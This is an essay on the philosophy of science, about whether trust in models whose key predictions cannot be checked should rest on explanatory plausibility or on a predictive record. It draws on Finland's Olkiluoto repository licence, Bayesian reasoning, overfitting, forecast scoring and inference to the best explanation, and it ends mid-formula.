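# Grounds for trusting untestable models: explanatory plausibility versus predictive success

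## When can a model's predictions not be checked?

Scientists, engineers and governments often have to act on predictions they cannot check first. Climate scientists model temperatures in 2100, waste engineers model tunnels that must hold radioactive material for 100,000 years, and AI developers try to predict how their systems will behave in situations that nobody can stage safely. Philosophers of science disagree about whether trust in such a model could be justified by the quality of its explanations or by how well the model, or the people who built it, have predicted other things.

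In October 2026 the Finnish government made such a decision when it licensed Posiva to operate a repository for spent nuclear fuel on Olkiluoto island. The licence was the first of its kind in the world, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Construction had begun 22 years earlier (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Posiva may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium there, in about 3,300 canisters of iron and copper. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will surround each canister, and some 430 metres of bedrock will lie above. The aim is safe storage for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. Posiva expects to keep burying canisters until the 2120s, so few of the people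 who worked on the licence will live to see the tunnels closed, let alone learn whether the storage stays safe for that long.

Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) had no ancient repository to inspect, so it reviewed a safety case for Posiva's spent nuclear fuel repository. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. STUK examined how the barriers and their surroundings would develop and how they would prevent or slow a release. The regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). At one stage STUK had found uncertainties whose effects on long-term safety it still had to analyse, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay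 in Finnish repository licence review*. In August 2026 it concluded that the facility met the legal requirements. Posiva must now submit an updated long-term safety justification within ten years of the licence.

People who ask whether the government was entitled to rely on that conclusion tend to use one of two standards. The first, explanatory plausibility, is how credible a model's explanation is given background knowledge. The explanation here looks credible because copper corrodes slowly in oxygen-free water and swelling clay hinders the flow of water towards the canister. The second, a predictive record, is a history of predictions scored against outcomes. Olkiluoto starts at a disadvantage on this standard because no earlier spent-fuel repository has operated. Any record its modellers have comes from smaller and shorter trials.

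### Models, predictions, outcomes and explanations

A model is any representation that yields predictions about some part of the world, called its target. It may be a set of equations, a simulation, a trained network or a structured argument. Philosophers also use the word broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists climate simulations alongside the double-helix model of DNA and general-equilibrium models of markets. An AI product in use is usually the target of somebody's model, and the term "AI system" distinguishes the product from the model of it.

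Predictions can be about the past as well as the future. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, the philosopher Douglas ties prediction to what the predictor knows, not to when the event happens. A geologist who says what a drill will bring up is making a prediction even though the rock formed long ago, and even if another team already has the core, provided the geologist does not know the result. Accommodation, by contrast, means fitting a model to data the modeller already has. An outcome is what observers find when they look at the target, whenever they look.

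*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) describes an explanation as an answer to the question "why?" and not only "what?".

A model is untestable if nobody can compare the predictions that matter to a decision with outcomes before making that decision. Whether a model is untestable therefore depends on the decision as much as on the model. An engineer designing a harbour wall in 2026 cannot check a forecast of sea level in 2060, but an engineer designing its replacement after 2060 can compare the forecast with the measured level.

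### Five obstacles to a check

Often the predicted outcome is too far in the future to check before a decision must be made. People alive in 2100 will be able to compare the climate with today's projections, but governments choose power stations now. Observations made in the meantime can still inform later decisions, which is one reason to ask Posiva for a new safety justification after some years of operation.

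Some predictions are hard to check because they concern events that happen only once. Eleven European countries adopted a common currency on 1 January 1999, and the economists who forecast its effects had no earlier adoption of the euro to learn from. Later data only partly solve this problem, since nobody can observe the same countries over the same years without the euro. Probabilistic forecasts add a further difficulty. If a forecaster gives a one-off event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the true chance could have been 70 per cent, but it could also have been 55 or 95. This obstacle is permanent for a single event, although a forecaster can build a record from many different ones.

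A test may also cause the harm it is meant to check for. Before the first atomic bomb was exploded in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the atmosphere. The only full test was to explode a bomb, so they had to rely on calculation. In the form they gave it a year later, their argument was that hot air loses energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it, even on assumptions that exaggerate the danger. Sometimes a smaller test can replace the full one, but then there is doubt about whether the small case resembles the large one.

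Predictions about rare failures are hard to check because testing them takes so long. Aircraft designers aim for systems that fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 114,000 years to fly that long, and a fleet of a thousand would need 114 years. If a design sells widely and does not change, airlines eventually fly enough hours to check the prediction, but they carry passengers during those hours.

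The target may react to the prediction or the test. If a respected analyst announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Douglas mentions the philosopher Ernest Nagel's discussion of such reflexive predictions, in which human knowledge changes human behaviour. A target can also react to a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so regulators' measurements were a poor guide to what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers avoided this problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The obstacle is temporary if testers can find a check that the target does not detect. An analyst can likewise keep a forecast private, but not if it is supposed to guide a public decision.

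A single case may face several of these obstacles. The outcome at Olkiluoto is far in the future, the repository is the first of its kind, and a leak severe enough to reveal a flaw in the model would be the harm the model is meant to rule out.

### Some predictions or none

Some theories in fundamental physics come close to having no checkable predictions at all. Most models behind practical decisions make some predictions that people can check, even when nobody can check the one that matters most. For example, nobody can check a canister after 100,000 years, but Posiva can check how canisters, clay and machinery perform in the first decade. STUK's project manager Antti Tynkkynen expects those first years to show how the plans and systems work in practice.

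American regulators wrote the same position into law for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada. In *§ 63.101 Purpose and nature of findings*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that proof of long-term performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". It expects applicants to use complex predictive models supported by limited data from field and laboratory tests, site monitoring, and studies of natural analogues (places where similar materials have undergone similar processes for a very long time). Applicants may supplement the models and data with expert judgement. They must meet a standard of "reasonable expectation", which the commission's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation* defines as requiring less than absolute proof, because absolute proof is impossible for disposal over such long periods. They may not leave out an important parameter merely because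 it is hard to quantify.

So a decision-maker usually has some evidence, but it is hard to judge how far evidence about the checkable predictions bears on the uncheckable one. Ten years of corrosion measurements can test a model's predictions about early chemistry in the tunnels, but they are much less informative about what an ice sheet would do to the bedrock fifty thousand years later. Relying on the model for the later period means extrapolating, or applying it to cases unlike those on which anyone has tested it.

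### Predicting without explaining, and the reverse

Hempel and Oppenheim came close to holding that explaining and predicting are the same activity. If they were, a model's explanatory plausibility and its predictive record would hardly be rival standards. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly, because the glass heats and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than the glass.

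Hempel and Oppenheim treat the explanation of an event by general laws as a deductive argument. Its premises state particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ (for a thermometer placed in hot water, that the tube is glass, it contains mercury, and the water is hot), and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ (how glass and mercury expand, how glass conducts heat). Its conclusion, E, describes the event. For the explanation to be sound, E must follow from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, and the premises must be true and have content that experiment or observation could test.

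Hempel and Oppenheim observed that prediction has the same form as explanation. The argument is an explanation if the event is known first and the premises are supplied afterwards, and a prediction if someone derives the event before it happens. They therefore held that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration". They regarded the many everyday explanations that fail this requirement as incomplete. For example, a burst tyre may be why a car overturned, but nobody could have deduced the accident from the burst tyre and the car's high speed alone.

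Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis. It holds that an adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and that an adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer is the usual counterexample to the second claim. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, and given a suitable regularity one can deduce the rain from it, but as Douglas remarks, it is a lousy explanation of the weather. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and accompanies the rain, while the barometer itself has no effect on the weather.

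Evolutionary theory is the standard counterexample to the claim that explanations are potential predictions. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains rather than predicts. Biologists can explain why a lineage of land mammals became whales, even though they could not have predicted whales from those ancestors. In the same year, Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics can explain a single event that, according to the theory itself, nobody could have predicted.

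By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis, though a few tried to repair it. Suchting's *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* reformulated it to avoid some of the criticisms. Douglas does not want to revive the thesis, but she thinks the reaction against it went too far. She sees explanations as tools for generating new predictions, and considers an explanation that generates none scientifically suspect. Her definition of prediction also somewhat weakens the evolutionary example. By that definition, palaeontologists made a successful prediction about the distant past when they used evolutionary theory to decide which Devonian rocks should contain an animal between fish and four-legged creatures, and then found *Tiktaalik* in the Canadian Arctic. But the theory still gives almost no guidance on which species will exist in ten million years, which is the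 sort of prediction an untestable model has to supply.

Pumping some of the air out of a sealed chamber will make a barometer inside it fall, whatever the weather. Someone who knew only the instrument's long record would have no reason to expect this, but someone who understood why it works would. Understanding evolution, however, cannot replace a forecast when a decision requires one.

### Putting the two standards into one sum

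Bayes's rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, offers a way to compare the standards. Its odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

For a hypothesis H, a rival R and evidence E, this amounts to

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

The prior odds state how much more probable H is than R before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if R is true. (The formula comes from writing Bayes's rule once for H and once for R and dividing one by the other, whereupon the overall probability of the evidence cancels.)

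Suppose an engineer thinks it 20 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 4) that a corrosion model is sound. The model predicts a narrow range for a measurement after ten years, and the measurement falls inside it. If the engineer thinks this had a 90 per cent chance of happening with a sound model and a 30 per cent chance with an unsound one, the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are then 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A second success of the same kind, if independent of the first, would raise them to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If the predicted range had been so wide that an unsound model had an 85 per cent chance of passing, the ratio would have been about 1.06, and one success would have raised the engineer's estimate only from 20 per cent to 21 per cent.

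A predictive record enters through the likelihood ratio. The number of successes matters less than how surprising each would have been if the model were wrong. Philosophers debating novel prediction disagree about whether it also matters that the modeller did not know the result beforehand. Explanatory plausibility enters mostly through the prior odds. A mechanism that fits well-established chemistry deserves better odds before any test than one that conflicts with it. The mechanism also helps determine how probable the model makes each observation, and some philosophers give explanation a further role by defending inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its known rivals.

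Observations cannot help us choose between rival models that agree about everything anyone can observe in time. For example, two corrosion models might give identical figures for the first ten years but diverge after ten thousand. Every measurement in the first decade is equally probable under both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many accurate measurements engineers collect in that decade. The models then differ only in how plausible they seemed beforehand. An engineer who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the more reassuring model and a critic who started at 1 to 4 would still disagree just as much at the end of the decade.

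## What does a record of correct predictions show?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in the opening essay of *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Critics had complained that the textbook theory of the firm assumes businesspeople compare the cost of making one more unit with the income from selling it, which real businesspeople do not do. Friedman replied with the example of an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he estimates the angles by eye, solves the equations of motion in his head and makes the balls travel accordingly. Nobody believes that he does this, but he would not be an expert if he could not reach much the same result some other way.

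Friedman thought that firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to close, so the survivors behave roughly as if they had calculated how to maximise it. This is quite a plausible explanation of why a false assumption can give true predictions, so Friedman was relying a little on plausibility, the standard he dismissed. He also accepted that theories have limits. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather, and he thought only experience shows where it stops working. This is a problem for users of an untestable model, who have no experience of the cases that matter most. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds Friedman's essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can draw several different methodologies from it. On the simplest reading, a good predictive record is all a theory needs.

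### Prediction and accommodation

It is not obvious what should count towards a record. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines an heir choosing between two financial advisers. Both can explain the past five years of price changes in detail, but one proposed his account before the five years began and the other worked hers out afterwards. Most people would prefer the first. Predictivism is the view that they have good reason to, because data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if somebody built it to fit them.

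An experiment with light helped to make this view popular. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a French Academy competition. Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The philosopher William Whewell later argued that a theory could not predict such a surprising result by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). He thought such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them.

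John Maynard Keynes gave a better argument for Mill's side in 1921. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, drawn from what they already know. That reason makes the hypothesis more credible, but onlookers mistakenly credit the timing, which would not make a pure guess any more credible.

Predictivists often cite Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 he described three missing elements in detail, and chemists found all three within fifteen years. He predicted that the one now called germanium would have an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5, and the modern figures are 72.6 and 5.3. The Royal Society awarded him its Davy Medal in 1882, after the first two discoveries. But Lothar Meyer, who had drawn up a similar table and was far more cautious about predicting new elements, shared the medal. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the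 field*, think it remains unclear whether the predictions or the orderly arrangement of the known elements persuaded chemists. A fair record would also have to include the elements Mendeleev predicted that do not exist, including one lighter than hydrogen.

Most predictivists now concede much of Keynes's point. They defend weak predictivism, which holds that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, while strong predictivists think prediction has value of its own. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall defends a version that ignores timing and considers only whether the data were needed to construct the theory. For example, physicists can use the light and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands give no independent support to the idea that light is a wave, because the calculation already assumes it. The bright spot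 does support the idea, because it follows from the wave theory without such adjustment, and it would have supported it even if Fresnel had known about the spot for years.

### A line and a curve through ten points

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in known data.

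Suppose an engineer takes ten readings at equal intervals. The true values lie on a straight line, but each reading has a random error, typically about one unit. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its height and its slope, and will miss most of the points slightly. A ninth-degree polynomial, a curve with powers up to the ninth in its equation, has ten adjustable parameters and can pass through all ten points exactly.

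The polynomial fits better because it also fits the errors, which will be different next time. If the sixth reading is one unit too high, the polynomial's forecast for the eleventh rises by 252 units and the line's by about 0.13. If all ten readings have errors of about that size, the polynomial will typically miss the true eleventh value by about 430 units and the line by about 0.7.

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate, from known data alone, how well a family of curves will predict new data from the same source. Its score is

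log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the best-fitting curve in the family M, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Higher scores are better. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width, the first term is a constant, C, minus half the sum of the squared misses (measured in units of the typical error). For ten points scattered around a true line, the best-fitting line leaves squared misses that add up to about 8, so it scores C − 4 − 2, or C − 6. The polynomial misses nothing but pays for ten parameters, so it scores C − 10. The line wins despite its worse fit. It would have lost if its squared misses had added up to more than 16, because misses that large would suggest that the truth was not a straight line.

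Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start. If we can calculate both theories' Akaike scores, we should compare the scores and ignore how the theories were built. If we cannot, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. So Keynes was right that timing is not itself evidence about the world, but an outsider who cannot inspect a theory can still learn something about it from the timing.

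Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula could replace prediction in practice. Akaike's result holds only under certain assumptions, and it covers inferring a pattern from noisy readings, not inferring a theory that explains the pattern. Large neural networks are another reason for doubt, because many have more parameters than training examples and still predict new cases well. Their developers therefore rely on tests with held-back data rather than a count of parameters. Both Akaike's score and these tests require new data to resemble the old, so neither can use readings from a warm century to show how a repository will behave under an ice sheet.

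### Tests that a false theory would fail

Karl Popper wanted predictions to be risky. He complained that Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain any event, so no event could count against them. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the Newtonian figure, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 could have measured a different value. But Popper did not think that passing such a test made a theory even probable, so his account is less useful than his reputation suggests to anyone who must rely on a theory.

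Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that passing a test can be good evidence for a hypothesis. She calls a test severe to the extent that the hypothesis, if false, would be unlikely to pass it. In terms of Bayes's rule (which is not Mayo's own framework), passing a severe test would be improbable under the rival hypothesis, so a pass gives a large likelihood ratio.

Novel predictions often provide severe tests, but Mayo points out that data can test a hypothesis severely without being novel. A teacher who averages her pupils' test scores and concludes that their mean score is 1,100 has built her hypothesis entirely from the data. It is still extremely well supported, because the scores could hardly have produced that average if the hypothesis were false. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later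 traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated pairs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent, so picking out a striking correlation afterwards does not test it severely.

### Evidence about the predictor

A record of correct predictions is sometimes stronger evidence about the predictor than about a particular theory. Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), imagined someone who writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another person watches the 99 tosses, records them and adds a guess about the hundredth. Their lists are identical, but most people would trust the first person's final entry far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 600 billion billion billion. Even someone who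 had put the odds at a trillion to one against anyone having a reliable method of predicting tosses should now believe that the predictor has such a method.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. In his version, the two people seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see a pattern in the results. A predictor's record therefore matters most when other people cannot see why the predictions succeed, as is often the case for a minister who receives an expert's model.

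Barnes also suggests that a correct prediction can support a scientist's background beliefs about how the world works. These beliefs are presumably among the scientist's reasons for publicly backing a theory before the data arrive, so they gain support along with the theory if the prediction comes true. This is one way a record of correct predictions could bear on an untestable prediction, provided that the untestable prediction depends on the same beliefs.

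The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues against predictivism in *Predictions are overrated* (2020). She accepts that predictions help us decide how far to trust scientists, but denies that they determine the worth of a theory. She describes a scam in which someone sends different stock-market guesses to many people, then writes again only to those who received the correct guess. If the sender starts with 8,000 people, and each week tells half of those remaining that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, 1,000 people will have seen three correct forecasts in a row after three weeks. Hossenfelder would judge a theory by its explanatory power, meaning how much data it fits, and how well, for the number of assumptions it makes, and she thinks it irrelevant when anyone did the calculation.

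Her measure resembles Akaike's, and Hitchcock and Sober would agree that experts who can apply such a measure directly don't need to ask who predicted what. But there is no agreed way to count the assumptions in a repository's safety case or in an economist's judgement. Explanatory power in her sense also doesn't distinguish between two models that fit all the known data equally well with equally few assumptions. And people who must act on a prediction they cannot check often need to know how far to trust the scientists. The scam is a good reason to demand the whole record, since anyone who saw all 14,000 letters sent over the three weeks would notice that half of the forecasts failed each week.

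### How to score a record

Forecasters often give probabilities, so a scorer cannot just count how many forecasts were right. One check is whether the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, though. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ann forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 60 per cent on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 10 per cent on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

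The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, distinguishes the two. In its common form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Ann scores 0.21 and Ben scores 0.15. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

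A Brier score means little without a baseline. In a desert where it rains on one day in 100, someone who knows only that average can forecast a 1 per cent chance of rain every day and score about 0.01, far better than Ben. But that forecaster has not improved on the local average, while Ben's score is 29 per cent lower than the 0.21 he would have got by repeating his own town's average. The score also reveals little about forecasts of very rare events until the record is very long. Checking whether events given a chance of one in a thousand happen that often takes many thousands of forecasts.

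### Elections and the weather

Northcott (2017) is closer to Friedman than most philosophers are. In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, he uses two cases to argue that scientists should choose prediction when they cannot have both prediction and explanation.

The American presidential election of 2012 is one example. Polling aggregators combined thousands of polls, weighting some more than others and adjusting for likely bias. On the morning of the election, betting odds gave Mitt Romney about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and one futures market gave him 28 per cent. Several aggregators correctly predicted the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of the result for Barack Obama's share of the national vote. But their methods could not explain why people voted as they did.

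Political scientists had tried to do better with models of "fundamentals" such as economic growth and incumbency. They had fewer than 20 elections with good data and thousands of economic variables to choose from, so there was a serious risk of overfitting. The best models missed the incumbent party's vote share by two to three points on average. Northcott thinks this is less impressive than it sounds, because vote shares are rarely far from 50 per cent and the error in the gap between the candidates is roughly twice as large. The models often predicted the wrong winner. They also relied on different causes but were about equally accurate, so he sees no reason to believe any of their explanations.

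His other case is weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts were 20 years earlier, thanks to better data, faster computers and constant trial and error. When modellers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gave mountains a more realistic effective height, winds in some regions became too strong. They doubled the height, which was less realistic, and the forecasts improved. They also tried linking the atmosphere to the ocean, which is preferable in theory, but left the link out of the simulations they reported because it made the results slightly worse.

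Northcott concludes that theory alone cannot establish an explanation. Explaining an event by its causes requires identifying real causes, and he thinks only empirical success can show that someone has done so. His definition of success includes controlled experiments elsewhere and well-supported accounts of past events. His view would therefore allow an explanation of how a copper canister will corrode, but only if evidence from a laboratory or another site supported it first.

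The weather case is weaker evidence against theory than it appears, because the equations of fluid motion remained central to the model throughout. A clearer example of predictive success without theory dates from 2025, when the European Centre began running a machine-learning model alongside its physical one. The new model learned from decades of past weather and contains no equations of fluid motion. It is more accurate than the physical model on many measures, although the physical model helped to produce its training data.

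The election case looks weaker after 2016. The Huffington Post and FiveThirtyEight ran two of the four aggregators that Northcott singles out for their success in 2012. In 2016 the Huffington Post gave Hillary Clinton a 98 per cent chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave her 71 per cent. She lost, so their Brier scores for that one event were 0.96 and 0.50. Polls in several decisive states had erred in the same direction. Because state errors can be correlated in this way, calling every state correctly in 2012 counts as far fewer than 50 independent successes.

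Northcott himself warns that purely predictive models are hard to carry over to new cases, and that a poll aggregator has to build a new model for each election. This is less of a problem for weather forecasters, who see an outcome every day and can correct their mistakes. A model of a repository after 50,000 years has to work in new conditions without that correction.

### Successful theories that were false

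In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a theory's success does not show it to be true. He listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, among them the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. The argument that today's successful theories will probably be rejected too became known as the pessimistic induction. Even Fresnel's theory fits the pattern, since his light waves travelled through an elastic ether that physicists no longer believe in.

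Defenders of scientific realism, who hold that mature scientific theories are at least approximately true, reply that Laudan's standard for success was too weak, and that his list gets shorter if only novel predictions count. They add that the parts of a theory responsible for its novel predictions tend to survive, as Fresnel's mathematics of waves did when physicists abandoned the ether. Critics point to false claims that did produce novel successes, including some in Ptolemy's astronomy. A more modest position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Leconte, is that predictive success shows some part of a theory to be true without showing which part. This is little help to someone who must extrapolate, because the prediction that matters may depend on a false part.

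Both sides also need to know how often the theories scientists propose are true. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions an objection by Magnus and Callender that nobody knows this. Suppose one in a thousand proposed theories is true, and that true theories always pass a certain test while false ones pass it 1 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 theories, one true theory and about ten false ones will pass, so a theory that passes has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true. If half of all proposed theories were true, a theory that passed would have about a 99 per cent chance of being true.

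The career of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggests that these things matter even when a theory's predictions are good, though Friedman might have disagreed. Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit, and Le Verrier used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet must be to pull it off course. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the place he gave. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, and in 1859 he proposed that unseen matter, perhaps another planet, lay closer to the sun. He was using the same theory and much the same method, and had one of the best predictive records in the history of science. Astronomers searched for the planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a different explanation of gravity.

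## What does a plausible explanation show?

Le Verrier argued for both Neptune and Vulcan by inferring that the best explanation he could find for an irregular orbit was true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his warning that several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, and that we are entitled to accept one only if we can reject the others. He said little about how to reject them, beyond suggesting that people prefer hypotheses that are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and that explain more.

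People reason like this every day. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you hear that two friends who had a terrible row were seen jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. You might withdraw that conclusion if you learned that they were former business partners with money matters to settle. The method appeals to anyone with an untestable model because it uses existing evidence, but it can go wrong when someone lacks a single relevant fact.

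### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, pointed out that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct, but we learn almost nothing from it. A good conspiracy theory would explain a lot if it were true, but it is unlikely to be true.

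Lipton thought that advising scientists to infer the most likely explanation would be like advising chefs to cook the tastiest meals. He claimed instead that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. One of his examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at a Vienna hospital in the 1840s. Between 1841 and 1846, about one mother in ten died in one of its maternity wards, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about one in thirty in the other. Overcrowding or bad air in the district could not explain the difference if both wards had them. But medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only, and Semmelweis concluded that they were carrying something infectious on their hands. He made them disinfect, and by 1848 the death rate in that ward had fallen to about one in eighty.

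Semmelweis's disinfection was a test, so the example doesn't quite show what an explanation can do on its own. Without that test, he would still have had a good explanation of the difference between the wards, but much weaker grounds for believing it. Lipton himself accepted that it is unclear why the explanation that gives the deepest understanding should also be the likeliest, or why ours should be "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He replied that there is a similar mystery about every other method of reasoning from evidence.

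### Which virtues make an explanation more probable?

Philosophers call the features that make an explanation good its explanatory virtues. Common ones are scope (explaining many kinds of fact), precision, simplicity, unification, fit with background knowledge, and mechanism (showing how the cause produces the effect). In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Cabrera considers whether such virtues make a hypothesis more probable, and his answer depends on the virtue.

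Fit with background knowledge has the clearest link to truth, because a hypothesis that fits well with what we know is one that is probable given what we know. If a beer is missing from Cabrera's fridge, it is more likely that his wife drank it than that aliens took it. But background knowledge can be wrong. For about 20 years, most physicists rejected Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles, largely because they already had excellent reasons to think light was a wave.

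Simplicity has a good defence when it means making fewer assumptions. If A and B are any two claims, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

so a theory that needs only A to explain the evidence is at least as probable as the same theory with B added. This doesn't settle much when two theories make different assumptions, as they usually do. It also doesn't show that an elegant theory is more likely to be true than a clumsy one.

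Scope, precision and mechanism tend to make a hypothesis less probable, because a hypothesis that makes more claims can be false in more ways. Scientists still have good reason to want them, because a model that predicts a narrow range, like the engineer's corrosion model, gains more support from a successful test. A precise prediction about a canister 80,000 years from now also starts out less probable, but no one can measure the result in time to raise that probability.

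Some philosophers have tried to justify the virtues by their record instead. Whewell thought that no theory that unified very different facts had ever proved false, but Newton's theory of gravity later did. Cabrera also mentions Elliott Sober's objection that we remember the beautiful theories that succeeded and forget those that scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

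### Explanation and Bayes's rule

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who doubts that science can tell us much about unobservable things, argued that explanatory virtues should play no part in Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that, by Bayes's rule, some evidence would raise a woman's probability for a hypothesis to 50 per cent, but she always adds ten percentage points for a good explanation. Before the evidence arrives, she will sell a bookmaker a ticket for £50 that pays £100 if the hypothesis is true. They agree to cancel the sale if the evidence never arrives. If it does arrive, she will buy the ticket back for £60, losing £10 whether or not the hypothesis is true. With a small side bet, the bookmaker can ensure that she also loses if the evidence never arrives.

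Most defenders of inference to the best explanation avoid this trap by using explanatory virtues to choose the prior odds and the likelihoods, then applying Bayes's rule as usual. This seems right, but it provides limited guidance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream Bayesians consider any coherent set of priors as good as any other, so they have no special reason to favour good explanations. Others defend giving good explanations bonus points. In experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, people who gave more weight to explanation than Bayes's rule allows tended to make more accurate judgements.

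Explanation at least gives people with different priors something to discuss. The engineer and the critic could not settle their disagreement about the two corrosion models with ten years of identical predictions. They could still ask which model's chemistry better fits what is known about copper, and one of them might change their mind.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch instead thinks a good explanation accounts for what we observe while being hard to vary, according to a *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity*. One of his examples of a bad explanation, which *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) repeats, is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad when her daughter has to return to Hades. Any other god with any other grievance would have explained winter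 equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Changing this to give both hemispheres summer in July would ruin the explanation.

Deutsch also thinks experiments can refute a theory without contradicting its predictions. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he considers the theory that everything possible happens. Every result is consistent with it, but if an experiment kept giving the same result and a rival theory explained why, he would count the first theory as refuted.

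*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which is about explaining how neural networks work, turns the idea into a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it would only lower

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

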